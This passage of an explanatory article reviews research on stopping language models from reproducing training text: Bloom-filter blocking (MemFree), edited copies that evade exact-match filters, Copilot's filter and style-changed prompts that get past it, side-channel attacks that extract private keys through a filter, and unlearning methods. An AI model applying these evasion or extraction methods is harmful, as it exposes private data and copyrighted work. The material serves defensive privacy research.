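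If the stored set is complete, MemFree guarantees that the model never generates ten consecutive tokens from the training data, but it doesn't prevent shorter copies. For example, a phone number may take up fewer than ten tokens. If the words before it differ from those in the training data, MemFree finds no matching 10-gram and the model can output the number in full.

The method works with any way of choosing tokens. In top-k sampling, for example, the filter removes forbidden tokens before the decoder selects the k most likely, so there are still k candidates to draw from. However, the short Python program that Ippolito and colleagues published stops checking once it finds a permitted token. That is safe with greedy decoding, which always picks that token and which they used in all their MemFree experiments. With random sampling, a developer would need to check the other candidates too,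 because the decoder could draw a less likely token that completes a stored 10-gram.

### The Bloom filter

The stored set must fit in memory and be fast enough to check at every token. A suffix array, the sorted index that Lee and colleagues used for deduplication, would give exact answers but take up a lot of space. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, put its size at 7 bytes per token and count 334 billion tokens in the Pile, GPT-Neo's training dataset. A suffix array for the Pile would therefore need about 2.3 terabytes.

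Ippolito and colleagues instead used a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that Burton Bloom devised in 1970. It consists of a row of m bits, all 0 at first, and k hash functions. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. To add a 10-gram, the program computes its k numbers and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a 10-gram, it computes the k numbers again and checks those bits. The 10-gram was probably added if all the bits are 1, and was never added if any bit is 0.

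The uncertainty arises because 10-grams share bits. With two hash functions, for example, one stored phrase might set bits 3 and 7 while another sets bits 1 and 7. If a new phrase's numbers are 1 and 3, both bits will already be set, although nobody added that phrase. This is a false positive, and in MemFree it blocks a harmless token. False negatives are impossible because a bit never changes back to 0.

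With N stored items, the chance of a false positive is approximately

p = (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

For a given amount of memory, p is lowest when k = (m/N) × ln 2. About half the bits are then 1, so an item that was never added passes all k checks with probability (1/2)^k. Substituting for k and solving for m gives the size of the filter:

m = −N ln(p) / (ln 2)² bits

A Bloom filter with a false-positive rate of 1% needs about 9.6 bits for each 10-gram, however long the text of the 10-gram is, and works best with 7 hash functions. Ippolito and colleagues report a 1.6-gigabyte filter for repeated 10-grams and a 40.5-gigabyte filter for every 10-gram in the Pile. At that rate, the filters can hold about 1.3 billion and 34 billion entries, respectively.

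The larger figure is surprisingly small. A text has almost as many 10-grams as tokens, so the Pile has about 334 billion by Merrill and colleagues' count, ten times as many as the filter could hold at 1%. Repetition would explain the gap only if most of the Pile were repeated, but in *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) found that only about 1.6% of the 50-character strings (roughly 12 tokens each) in a large part of the Pile recurred elsewhere in that part.

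Marone and Van Durme built their own Bloom filter of the Pile to let people check whether a document was in it. Their filter is only 27 gigabytes, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because it stores non-overlapping 50-character pieces instead of every 50-character string. A filter that stored only every tenth 10-gram of the Pile would need almost exactly 40 gigabytes for a false-positive rate of 1%. That may be a coincidence, since Ippolito and colleagues describe adding each 10-gram and do not discuss the gap. The difference would matter because a filter of non-overlapping 10-grams could let through exact copies of up to 18 tokens.

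Overlapping entries create a privacy risk. A Bloom filter contains no readable text, but Marone and Van Durme point out that if it stores every n-gram, anyone with a copy could rebuild documents from it. An attacker would start from a known passage, try each possible next token, keep the one that produces a match in the filter, and repeat. A developer who uses MemFree to protect private data would therefore have to keep the filter secret.

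### Which n-grams to store

The value of n determines what counts as copying. If n is too small, the filter blocks everyday phrases, and if it is too large, short memorised passages get through. A larger n also tends to produce more distinct n-grams, which makes the filter larger. Ippolito and colleagues chose 10 after looking at examples, and they call the choice cautious. It blocks some harmless text, such as the sentence about the quick brown fox and the word "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious", which is at least ten tokens long.

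Merrill and colleagues later measured how often text overlaps with the Pile by chance. They checked Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected, and found that it already contained 95% of their token pairs, 2% of their 10-grams and practically none of their 100-grams. A limit of ten tokens thus leaves most original writing alone, but a complete filter would still find about 20 matches in 1,000 tokens of new human text.

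Text written by models overlaps with the Pile more than text written by people does. Of the 10-grams generated by Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile, 7% appeared in it under ordinary sampling and 31% at a temperature of zero (greedy decoding). Many of the longer matches were software licences and standard lines of code, including a 64-token passage from the Apache License that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. A filter may therefore mostly block text that is meant to be copied.

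Storing only repeated 10-grams makes the filter about 25 times smaller. Ideally, it would contain only the passages the model has memorised, but finding them would mean running the whole training set through the model again. Ippolito and colleagues used repetition as a proxy for memorisation because models are much more likely to memorise repeated text. They describe storing 10-grams that occur more than once, but their experiments used a threshold of ten occurrences.

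Counting short runs catches more altered copies than counting whole passages, because altered copies often share 10-grams. In the copies that Shilov and colleagues altered by inserting a token after every 20, at least half of the 10-grams would survive and count towards the threshold. But because of the threshold, the filter no longer guarantees that rare text is blocked. A private letter that appears once in the training data is not in the filter, except for any parts that match common phrases. Deduplication can make this worse by bringing a passage below the threshold, since the model can still memorise the remaining copy.

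### The reduction in exact copying

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on four GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They could not use GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, because the training data of those models is secret. They ran the prefix-suffix test on each model, with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The test passages were 30,000 strings from the Pile that Carlini and colleagues had released, in 30 groups of 1,000 according to how often each string occurs, from a few times to roughly 200.

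The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly without a defence, but only 4 with MemFree. Each of those 4 occurs fewer than ten times in the training data, too few for their 10-grams to be included in the filter.

A count of only 4 is surprising, since over a third of the test strings occur fewer than ten times. One likely reason is that a 10-gram can be much more common than the passage around it, and a single stored 10-gram anywhere in the 50 tokens is enough to prevent an exact match. The other likely reason is false positives. If each token has a 1% chance of a false match, there is a 39% chance of at least one in 50 tokens, so the filter would prevent some exact matches even if it stored none of the passage's 10-grams.

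Many of the altered outputs were still near-verbatim copies, so the count of exact copies is a poor measure of how much of the original wording remains. MemFree still made outputs less similar to the original overall, especially for passages with many duplicates, but it had little effect on outputs that were already different.

### Speed and the number of changes

The checks take very little time. One processor core handled 10,000 lookups in 49.8 milliseconds, or about 5 microseconds each. Ippolito and colleagues report an average of 42.1 "queries" for each output of 50 tokens. Since every token needs at least one lookup, this number presumably counts only rejected candidates. The total would then be about 92 lookups, taking roughly half a millisecond. A few outputs needed far more, including one with 1,111 matches. Wei and colleagues later used MemFree with a list of protected books and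 news articles, and measured generation at 92% to 99% of normal speed.

In 6,000 outputs from the largest model, MemFree usually changed fewer than five of the 50 tokens. Matches were especially common at the first token and again at about the tenth. The prompts came from the training data, so the true next token often completed a stored 10-gram immediately. Changing that token breaks every 10-gram that contains it, but the model can then return to the memorised passage and copy nine tokens before the next match, so a perfectly memorised passage of 50 tokens needs only about five changes.

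### False positives and effects on useful text

The filter treats the official name of a law the same way as a copied paragraph. To estimate the harm, Ippolito and colleagues took the reference answers from several standard benchmarks and looked up their 10-grams in the filter. If a reference answer contains a match, a model with MemFree can't produce that answer word for word. The table gives some of the results.

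| Reference texts | Texts with at least one match | Share of 10-grams that match |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of US bills (BillSum) | 88.6% | 3.0% |
| Abstracts of medical papers (PubMed) | 92.3% | 1.7% |
| Abstracts of scientific preprints | 86.8% | 1.4% |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 18.5% | 1.6% |
| Answers about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD 2.0) | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| Answers in a conversation (CoQA) | 0.5% | 10.6% |
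| German news summaries (MLSum) | 58.7% | 2.6% |
| Spanish news summaries (MLSum) | 42.3% | 2.2% |
| Russian descriptions of facts (WebNLG) | 99.6% | 42.9% |

Ippolito and colleagues say the rates are high for legal and scientific summaries because the source documents are probably in the Pile. Length probably matters at least as much, since a text with 200 10-grams has an 87% chance of at least one false positive even if none of its wording is in the filter. For the preprints, 1.4% of 10-grams match and the expected error rate is 1%, so most of the matches must be errors. For the bills, about two thirds of the matches seem to be real. These include the titles of long-standing laws, such as the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which a summary has to reproduce exactly.

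Short answers rarely reach ten tokens, so few contain a match. Those that do are often long names. For example, the filter matches part of the name of Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, so the model would have to shorten the name or give it incorrectly.

Blocking disrupts text in other languages more because GPT-Neo's vocabulary was built mainly for English. It splits foreign words into many pieces, so a 10-gram covers much less text. The three German words "zum neuen Vorsitzenden" ("as the new chairman") are enough for a match. In Russian, over 40% of all 10-grams match, so a model could hardly write a paragraph without being blocked.

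Ippolito and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- **Leaving out some sources.** The developer could omit text that the model may freely copy, such as Wikipedia and legal documents. This would help with the titles of laws, but someone has to decide what is safe to copy. The decision is also awkward to change later, because a standard Bloom filter can't delete an entry and the developer would have to rebuild it.
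- **Using longer n-grams.** This would free many names and stock phrases at the price of longer exact copies.
- **Lowering the error rate.** Reducing false positives from 1% to 0.1% takes about 4.8 more bits per entry, so the 1.6-gigabyte filter would grow to 2.4 gigabytes. The chance of a false positive in a text with 200 10-grams would fall from 87% to 18%. This is the cheapest of the remedies, and it doesn't weaken the protection against copying.

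In the same appendix, Ippolito and colleagues write that MemFree has "no observable impact" on the model's usefulness. They cite the low number of changes and the known error rate, but do not report benchmark scores with and without the filter. In the main text, they more cautiously predict no significant effect and leave the question to future work.

The benchmark figures don't contradict the claim outright, because they describe a worst case. Most summarisation tests give credit for partial overlap, so a model that replaces one word in a hundred would lose very little. The effect on a reader depends on which word is replaced. In one sample output about a Pennsylvania statute, the filter rejected "may" and the model wrote that a parent's rights "are not terminated" by a certain kind of proceeding. In another, the model replaced the Android function startActivity with startActivities, which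 expects a different kind of input. Either change would barely affect an average score, but the first alters a statement of law and the second could stop a program from working.

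## Edited copies that pass an exact-match filter

MemFree stops nearly all exact copying, but Ippolito and colleagues argue that filters of this kind give "a false sense of privacy". Much of the copied text still comes out with small edits, caused by the filter itself or by a user who writes the prompt in a different style. A developer who counts only exact matches will see the number fall from thousands to almost none after adding the filter, and may conclude that the training text is safe. A filter can also leak information when it works as intended, because blocking a text reveals that the text is in the filter's records.

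### How edits get past the filter

When MemFree rejects a token, the next most likely token is often a plural, synonym or misspelling of the original word. The context barely changes, so the model keeps predicting the memorised words that follow. In the sample outputs, "Wildlife" became "Wildife", "at least" became "at lest" and "claim" became "claims", while the surrounding text stayed largely the same. Ippolito and colleagues call this "cheating", though it requires no intention.

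An edited copy can still reveal personal information. In one sample, the training text contained a web link followed by a developer's email address. The filter rejected several tokens in the link, and the model wrote a different kind of link followed by the complete email address, which was the only personal information in the text.

Ippolito and colleagues consider the defence to have failed if a person would see the output as substantially copied. In many of the failures they read, the filter had changed only about one token in ten. Many of these outputs were lists of numbers, but others were ordinary prose. In 0.16% of cases, the filter raised the similarity to the original by more than 0.1. This can happen when the model's first choice is wrong and the filter blocks it, which returns the model to the memorised passage.

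The Pythia models gave similar results, although they produced more near-verbatim copies than GPT-Neo and MemFree was slightly less effective at reducing them. MemFree also reduced near-verbatim copying in a Pythia model trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, so MemFree and deduplication can work together.

### The 0.75 BLEU rule

To count near-verbatim copies, Ippolito and colleagues needed a cut-off. They treat a suffix s as memorised if the model's continuation g satisfies

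BLEU(g, s) > 0.75

They chose the threshold by reading examples, not by deriving it from a theory or a survey of readers. They preferred BLEU to edit distance because language-processing researchers find it easier to interpret. Anyone who knew the originals would recognise three of their examples from just above the threshold: a pop chorus with a few words added or dropped (0.79), a monologue about the word "nostalgia" that lacks one short sentence (0.79), and the opening of a copyright licence with a phrase missing (0.76).

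The researchers repeated the prefix-suffix test on GPT-Neo without any filter and counted the results under both definitions. In the worst case, twice as many passages counted as memorised under the BLEU rule as under exact matching. Up to half of the copies would therefore have passed an exact-match filter, even though no one was trying to evade it. The earlier estimates by Carlini and colleagues are also too low because they counted only exact matches.

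Ippolito and colleagues warn that their rule can both overcount and undercount copying. It is unclear whether a human judge would call every output scoring above 0.75 a copy. A list of consecutive numbers, for instance, can score highly because the model can count. The researchers also found memorised text in some outputs with lower scores. The email address above would be just as exposed if all the words around it were different.

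The researchers are more confident in the paper's appendix, where they call the threshold a "reliable lower bound" and report that every example above it showed unambiguous memorisation. The two statements are compatible if the appendix refers only to the examples they read. They also write that they set the threshold high to avoid false negatives. This is probably a slip, because a high threshold avoids false positives and makes false negatives more likely.

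Researchers can tolerate some of these errors when counting passages in a study, but a filter that blocked everything above 0.75 would also block some legitimate answers. Ippolito and colleagues give this as one reason not to simply replace exact matching with their rule.

The number of exact copies can also be a poor guide to privacy. *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* describes experiments that fine-tuned models on invented biographies containing personal details, then trained them to follow instructions. Models that had memorised the text better did not necessarily leak more of it in chat.

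### Five changes in 50 tokens

A copy can pass the filter with few changes. Suppose a model has memorised a passage perfectly, the filter has stored every 10-gram in it, and the prompt is the start of the passage. The filter forces a change at the first new token and again each time the model has copied nine more, so a 50-token copy needs only five changes, at tokens 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41.

Each changed token breaks every n-gram that contains it. Token 1 is at the edge of the text, so it breaks only one n-gram of each length. Each of the other four changed tokens breaks n n-grams of length n.

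| Length n | n-grams in the copy | Broken by the changes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 45/50 = 0.90 |
| 2 | 49 | 9 | 40/49 = 0.82 |
| 3 | 48 | 13 | 35/48 = 0.73 |
| 4 | 47 | 17 | 30/47 = 0.64 |

The two texts have the same length, so there is no brevity penalty, and

BLEU = (45/50 × 40/49 × 35/48 × 30/47)^(1/4) ≈ 0.76

The token-level edit similarity is 1 − 5/50 = 0.90. The passage counts as memorised under the 0.75 rule, even though its exact-match score is 0 and it contains no run of ten original tokens.

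The calculation assumes that the changed tokens match nothing in the reference. This is fairly safe even if the replacement is a common word such as "the", because BLEU caps the credit for repeated n-grams. A replacement could raise the score only by restoring an n-gram that another change had removed.

The result is so close to the threshold that small differences in the set-up can change whether a copy counts as memorised. With the same pattern of changes, a 100-token copy scores 0.753 and counts as memorised, while a 150-token copy scores 0.749 and does not, even though it reproduces more of the original. An edit-distance rule with a 10% limit, such as the one Google used for VaultGemma, would put the copy exactly on the limit at any of these lengths if the rule counted tokens.

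The choice of unit makes a much larger difference. Ippolito and colleagues calculated BLEU on words, and 50 tokens of the Pile are only about 25 words. If the five changes fall on evenly spaced words, starting with the first, the precisions for sequences of one to four words are 20/25, 15/24, 10/23 and 5/22, and BLEU is only 0.47. The rule would then miss a copy that keeps 20 of the 25 words in their original places.

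With MemFree, the measured BLEU averaged about 0.6 for GPT-Neo models of all four sizes. This average is not directly comparable with either calculated score, because it includes passages that were never memorised, which lower it, and passages that needed fewer than five changes, which raise it. But unrelated texts usually score close to 0, so an average of 0.6 means that much of the original wording gets through the filter. Some developers have since begun to publish rates of approximate memorisation alongside exact ones, as Google did in its report on *Gemma 2* (2024).

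### GitHub Copilot's filter

Copilot was the only deployed product that Ippolito and colleagues knew to be affected. In 2022 it ran on Codex, an OpenAI model that suggested code as a programmer typed. That June, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company introduced an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring whitespace. GitHub's FAQ, which Ippolito and colleagues reprint, mentioned "matches or near matches", so the filter was meant to catch somewhat more than exact matches, but GitHub did not publish the algorithm or define a near match.

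The researchers tested the filter with well-known pieces of code, including a fast inverse square root function made famous by the video game Quake. When they gave Copilot the start of the function in its usual form, it stopped before completing the code. When they changed the style of the prompt or the names in it, Copilot wrote the rest of the function in the altered style. Renaming a variable consistently doesn't change what a program does, so the result was still a working copy.

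Copilot also produced edited copies from unaltered prompts. Ippolito and colleagues gave it passages that occur very often in the Pile, and some of its continuations passed the filter because they differed from the original in a capital letter, a small error or spacing. GitHub described the filter as ignoring whitespace, but the researchers suspect that it treated tabs and spaces as different. They give examples but no rate, so it is unclear how often edited copies passed the filter in normal use. They sent the paper to researchers at GitHub and OpenAI before submitting it.

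GitHub still describes the filter in much the same way. In most Copilot products, GitHub compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with public code on its site and hides the suggestion if it finds "a match, or a near match". GitHub refreshes its index of public repositories every few months, so the filter can miss recent code. The index doesn't cover private repositories or code hosted elsewhere. GitHub says that typically under 1% of suggestions match. This figure counts only the matches the filter recognises, so it doesn't measure how many edited copies get through.

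GitHub has added an alternative to blocking. In August 2023, it began privately testing a feature that lists the repositories where matching code appears, along with their licences (GitHub, 2023). When the feature became generally available, GitHub also offered the check to users of other models through Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. GitHub had promised to indemnify business customers only if they used the blocking filter. It then extended the promise to those who allow matches, provided they comply with the licences that Copilot cites.

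Some newer products can reference matching code but cannot block it. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (February 2026), the coding agent, which works on tasks in the background, keeps matching code even if a customer has chosen to block it, and highlights it in a log with a link to the source. This is a reasonable approach to open-source code, which anyone may copy under the terms of its licence. It would not help with a leaked phone number, because a link to the source would add to the exposure. The system must also recognise a match to reference it, so an edited copy may appear without a reference.

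### Changes of style in GPT-3 and PaLM

Ippolito and colleagues next examined whether models that write English are vulnerable in the same way. They used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and two sizes of Google's PaLM, with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. None of the four had a copying filter in these tests. They wanted to know whether a model would still continue a memorised text when the prompt was in a different style, since a filter that checks for the original wording could miss that continuation.

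The training data was secret, so the researchers chose texts that the models had probably memorised, such as open-source licences, famous speeches and the openings of novels. Each prompt was the first 100 words of a text, either unchanged, with every space doubled, all in lower case, or all in upper case. The researchers compared the model's next 50 words with the true continuation under the 0.75 rule. The models usually kept to the style of the prompt, so the comparison must have allowed for capitals. Otherwise, an upper-case copy would have scored close to 0.

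The table gives the number of texts that each version of GPT-3 continued from memory.

| Texts | GPT-3 version | Original | Double spaces | Lower case | Upper case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 open-source licences | First | 23 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| | Second | 30 | 25 | 25 | 13 |
| 100 famous speeches | First | 20 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| | Second | 12 | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| 60 monologues | First | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
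| | Second | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 77 novel openings | First | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| | Second | 7 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The second version of GPT-3 continued 30 of the 42 licences when prompted with the original text, 25 when the prompt was in lower case and 13 when it was in upper case. Upper case reduced copying the most, probably because capitals split words into more tokens, and different ones, so the prompt looks unlike the training text.

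Across the 279 texts in the table, the two versions copied about equally often from prompts in their original form, 55 times for the first and 53 for the second. With upper-case prompts, the first copied once and the second 16 times. How much text a model can repeat is therefore a poor guide to how well it can repeat that text in another style. Both versions were reportedly the same size, and Ippolito and colleagues attribute the difference between them to training data and methods. Of the two PaLM models, the larger copied considerably more.

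These models were released between 2020 and 2022, so the counts are weak evidence of how much current models memorise. The researchers also chose texts that the models were likely to know, so the counts would not be typical even of GPT-3. However, to evade the filter this way, a model must recall a text and change its style at the same time. Models have since become much better at following style instructions, so the weakness has probably not disappeared by itself.

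A filter could catch some of these copies by converting everything to lower case and removing extra spaces before comparing texts, but it would still miss copies with synonyms, renamed variables or translated comments. Ippolito and colleagues consider it impossible to list every style in advance, and they expect the problem to grow as models improve. They suggest borrowing methods from plagiarism detection, which has long dealt with reordered and paraphrased text. Even so, in their 2023 conference slides, they describe a "cat-and-mouse game" between such defences and the people who try to get around them.

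They do not recommend giving up exact matching. It remains a quick test for indisputable copying, but finding no exact matches doesn't prove that a model's output is new.

### What a filter reveals by blocking

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) distinguishes between two privacy failures. A model can reproduce a training text, or it can merely reveal that the text was in its training data. Preventing one need not prevent the other. MemFree is meant to prevent reproduction, but it makes the model reveal more about which texts were in its training data.

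*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a filter that blocks stored training text can reveal what it stores. The filter creates a side channel, an unintended route by which part of a system gives away information, because the outputs it makes impossible depend on the training data. If the system produces a particular n-gram, that n-gram can't be in the stored set. If it fails to produce a text that it would almost certainly have produced without the filter, the filter probably blocked it, and the text is probably in the set. These inferences can be made whether or not the model memorised anything.

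The researchers first applied this to Copilot. They took several years of changes to a popular open-source project and used the filter's behaviour to infer which ones were in the training data. The method made some errors with older code, but Copilot could produce all the code added after October 2021 with the filter on. They concluded that OpenAI had stopped collecting training data around then, which matched the date for its other models. The test did little harm because the code was public, but it showed that the leak exists in a real product whose filter is secret.

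In their other test, a simulation, the researchers gave three GPT-Neo models a filter that blocked every 20-token sequence in the training data, then added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the filter. The models had never trained on these keys, but the researchers recovered about 90% of them through the models' output.

| Parameters in the GPT-Neo model | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
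|---|---|---|---|
| Keys recovered | 90.3% | 90.0% | 89.8% |
| Average number of queries | 376,000 | 338,000 | 344,000 |

The success rate was almost the same for all three models, although the largest has more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. With ordinary memorisation, a larger model would probably leak more. Here the secret was in the filter, and the model was only a way to query it.

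The attack requires some knowledge of the text next to the secret, which is easy to get for keys in a standard format but harder for a private letter. A provider might also notice hundreds of thousands of unusual queries, although Debenedetti and colleagues did not test monitoring as a defence.

Marone and Van Durme pointed out that anyone with a copy of a complete Bloom filter could rebuild documents from it. These results add that keeping the file secret is not enough if the public can use a system that consults it. The design in Ippolito and colleagues' experiments stores only repeated 10-grams, so it can leak less about rare secrets but also does not block them. To block a rare text, the developer has to store it in the filter, which makes it possible to leak.

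Training with differential privacy does not solve this. Its guarantee covers the trained model, but the filter compares output directly with the training text. Adding a single document to that text can turn a permitted output into a forbidden one with certainty, however much noise the developer used in training. Debenedetti and colleagues propose no remedy for output filters.

### Leaks caused by deduplication

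Deduplication can leak information for a related reason, which is that whether it keeps one example can depend on another. Someone can add a near-copy of a record to the training data, then look for traces of the near-copy in the finished model. If there are none, deduplication probably removed it because the original record was there too. This requires being able to add to the training data, which is a much stronger assumption than being able to query the model, but it is realistic for data from the open web, where anyone can publish a page.

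Debenedetti and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. They measured how many training images they could identify while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of other images. Without deduplication, the best attack identified 6.3%. With deduplication that deletes every copy of a repeated image, their attack identified 98.0%. When deduplication removed only exact duplicates and kept one copy of each, their attack identified 40.9%, because the planted copy sometimes survived in place of the original. They also describe a version for text that could reveal a single unknown word in an otherwise familiar document, such as the diagnosis on a medical form.

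The leak also undermines differential privacy if the developer deduplicates the data first. The guarantee assumes that the two datasets being compared differ in only one example. The researchers planted 256 near-copies of one image, so whether that image was present determined whether deduplication removed them all. After deduplication, the two datasets differed in 256 examples. The table compares the privacy budget calculated for the training step with the smallest budget consistent with the attack's success.

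| Calculated ε | Actual ε for the whole system |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 7.5 |
| 1.5 | at least 17 |
| 3 | at least 22 |

In the first row, the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to at least 1,800. The mathematics of DP-SGD is still correct, but it applies to the data that reaches the training step, not the data people originally supplied.

This complicates the advice from Kandpal and colleagues to deduplicate even when training privately. Debenedetti and colleagues still agree that developers should keep deduplicating, because the risk from repeated text is much greater in practice. To repair the broken guarantee, they propose calculating the privacy budget for the whole system, including the steps before and after training. They leave open how to do that for components such as filters, whose effect on privacy is hard to analyse.

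## Prompts, unlearning and edits to a trained model

Developers sometimes learn only after training that a model copies a particular text. A publisher may complain about an article, or a licensed collection of forum posts may turn out to contain pages from a novel. Retraining without the text would be slow and expensive, so the developer needs a way to stop the existing model from reproducing it. Wei and colleagues call this a copyright takedown, after the notices that copyright owners send to websites under American law. They built CoTaEval, the first benchmark for such takedowns, and tested eight methods, none of which did well on every measure.

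### The CoTaEval test

The benchmark assumes a blocklist of texts that the model must not reproduce. The texts are CNN news articles, each with questions and answers about its content, and book chapters, each with a summary. The researchers looked for texts that Llama 2 predicts easily, because the model is most likely to copy these at length, so the results describe difficult cases rather than typical ones.

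A model can copy a text from memory or from a document in its prompt, such as an article a chatbot finds through a web search. To test copying from memory, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on the news articles for three passes, then gave it the opening of each one. To test copying from retrieved documents, they put the whole text in the prompts of unmodified models. They left books out of the memory test because checking whether a model can still summarise a chapter requires showing it the chapter, and matching text could then come from memory or the prompt.

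CoTaEval compares each output with the true continuation on eight measures. Two measure the longest unbroken copy, in characters and in words. Five measure near-verbatim copying (ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L, accumulated common substrings, edit distance and MinHash similarity), and the last measures semantic similarity. CoTaEval combines them into a single win rate, which is the probability that a method's output is less similar to the original than the output of another randomly chosen method, on a random text and measure.

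A method's win rate depends on the other methods in the comparison. With the same settings, model and kind of text, MemFree's win rate is 45.7% in the main retrieval comparison and 63.0% in another, where it was compared only with the undefended model and two weaker versions of MemFree. Win rates are therefore comparable only within one experiment, and they don't measure how much copied text remains.

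Separate tests measure whether each method makes the model less capable or slower. The model answers questions about the listed articles and about other articles, and an F1 score measures how many words its answers share with the correct ones. It also writes summaries of books. Two benchmarks measure general ability: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten. The researchers also time how long the model takes to write 200 tokens.

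### Instructions, noise and subtraction

The easiest defence to apply is a system prompt, an instruction that the developer places before every conversation. Wei and colleagues tested three prompts of their own and three from commercial products. The one from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which forbids replies that violate the copyright of books, news articles or song lyrics, worked best.

Top-k perturbation adds random noise to the logits of the most likely tokens, here the top 50, with a standard deviation of 3. If the two leading tokens have logits of 5 and 3, a lead of 2, the noise reverses their order about 32% of the time. With a lead of 10, this happens less than 1% of the time. Memorised passages have large leads, so the noise disrupts them less than it disrupts ordinary writing.

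For MemFree, the researchers stored 6-grams from the blocklisted texts.

Reversed context-aware decoding, or R-CAD, searches the blocklist for the text c that is closest to the user's prompt x. At each step it runs the model twice, once with the prompt and once with the protected text, and subtracts one set of logits from the other:

P(next token) = softmax[(1 + α) × logit(token | x, output so far) − α × logit(token | c, output so far)]

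Wei and colleagues set α to 3. Suppose three tokens have logits of 5, 3 and 1 after the user's prompt, and adding the protected text raises the first to 9. Its new logit is 4 × 5 − 3 × 9 = −7, while the others stay at 3 and 1, so the model picks a different word. But if the model has memorised the passage well enough to give the first token a logit of 8 without the protected text, the new logit is 4 × 8 − 3 × 9 = 5, and that token still has a probability of 0.87. R-CAD may therefore be weakest on the passages that a model has memorised best. It also can't help when the protected text is in a retrieved document, because the prompt already contains that text and the subtraction would return roughly the original logits.

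### Four kinds of unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. It uses a forget set F, here the 1,000 blocklisted articles, and usually a retain set R, here 1,000 other articles. In the formulas, L is the average training loss, which is high when the model gives the true next token a low probability. Each method adjusts the weights to minimize its formula.

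| Method | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −L(F) |
| Gradient difference | −L(F) + L(R) |
| KL minimisation | −L(F) + KL(old model, new model) on R |
| Preference optimisation | L(F with "I don't know" as the answer) + L(R) |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the listed text less likely. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to protect the model's other abilities. KL minimisation instead protects them by penalising the new model when its probabilities on the retain set move away from the old model's, a distance measured by KL divergence. Preference optimisation trains the model to answer "I don't know" rather than directly making the listed text less likely.

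The term −L(F) has no lower limit, because the loss keeps rising as the probability of the true token approaches zero. Too much training can therefore ruin the model, while too little leaves the text in place. Wei and colleagues tried 25 combinations of learning rate and number of passes for each method, which took about 117 hours of GPU time in total. They consider this impractical for a developer who receives frequent takedown requests.

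### Average results

The table shows the results for articles copied from memory.

| Method | Win rate | F1, listed articles | F1, other articles | MMLU | MT-Bench | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.6% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
| Top-k perturbation | 28.9% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 14.7 | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 37.9 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
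| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 25.8 | 27.9 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| KL minimisation | 61.4% | 16.9 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Preference optimisation | 66.2% | 28.3 | 24.7 | 33.1 | 2.4 | 1.00 |

Three of the unlearning methods have the highest win rates, but gradient difference and KL minimisation left the model scoring worse than guessing on MMLU. Preference optimisation kept most of the MMLU score but halved the MT-Bench score. These losses are partly due to the researchers choosing the settings that reduced copying most while keeping at least about 40% of the original F1 scores. Two of the methods ended up close to that limit. Gentler settings would have preserved more ability but left more copying.

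R-CAD slows the model down by running it twice, and it can also worsen answers about articles in the blocklist. The main test did not show this second effect because R-CAD switches on only when the search finds a close enough match in the blocklist, and the test questions did not trigger it. When the researchers supplied the matching article for every question, the F1 score on listed articles fell from 40.5 to 5.7. With α = 1 it was 14.9, but the model copied more. People who ask about a listed article are presumably the most likely to trigger R-CAD.

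MemFree was barely better than no defence in the memory test. It did better with retrieved news articles, where it raised the win rate on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 15.9% without a defence to 62.8%, but it also lowered the F1 score on the listed articles from 59.5 to 51.4. On the smaller model, using 12-grams instead of 6-grams avoided nearly all of this kind of loss but allowed more copying.

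System prompts gave the least consistent results. With retrieved news, the instruction had the highest win rate of any method on the 7-billion-parameter model (59.1%) but only 28.4% on the 70-billion-parameter one. It had almost no effect on Gemma 2, whose makers did not train it to use system prompts. The open model DBRX has its own system prompt that mentions copyright, which raised its win rate from 28.2% to 38.3%. Bing Chat's prompt did not help DBRX.

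### The longest surviving copies

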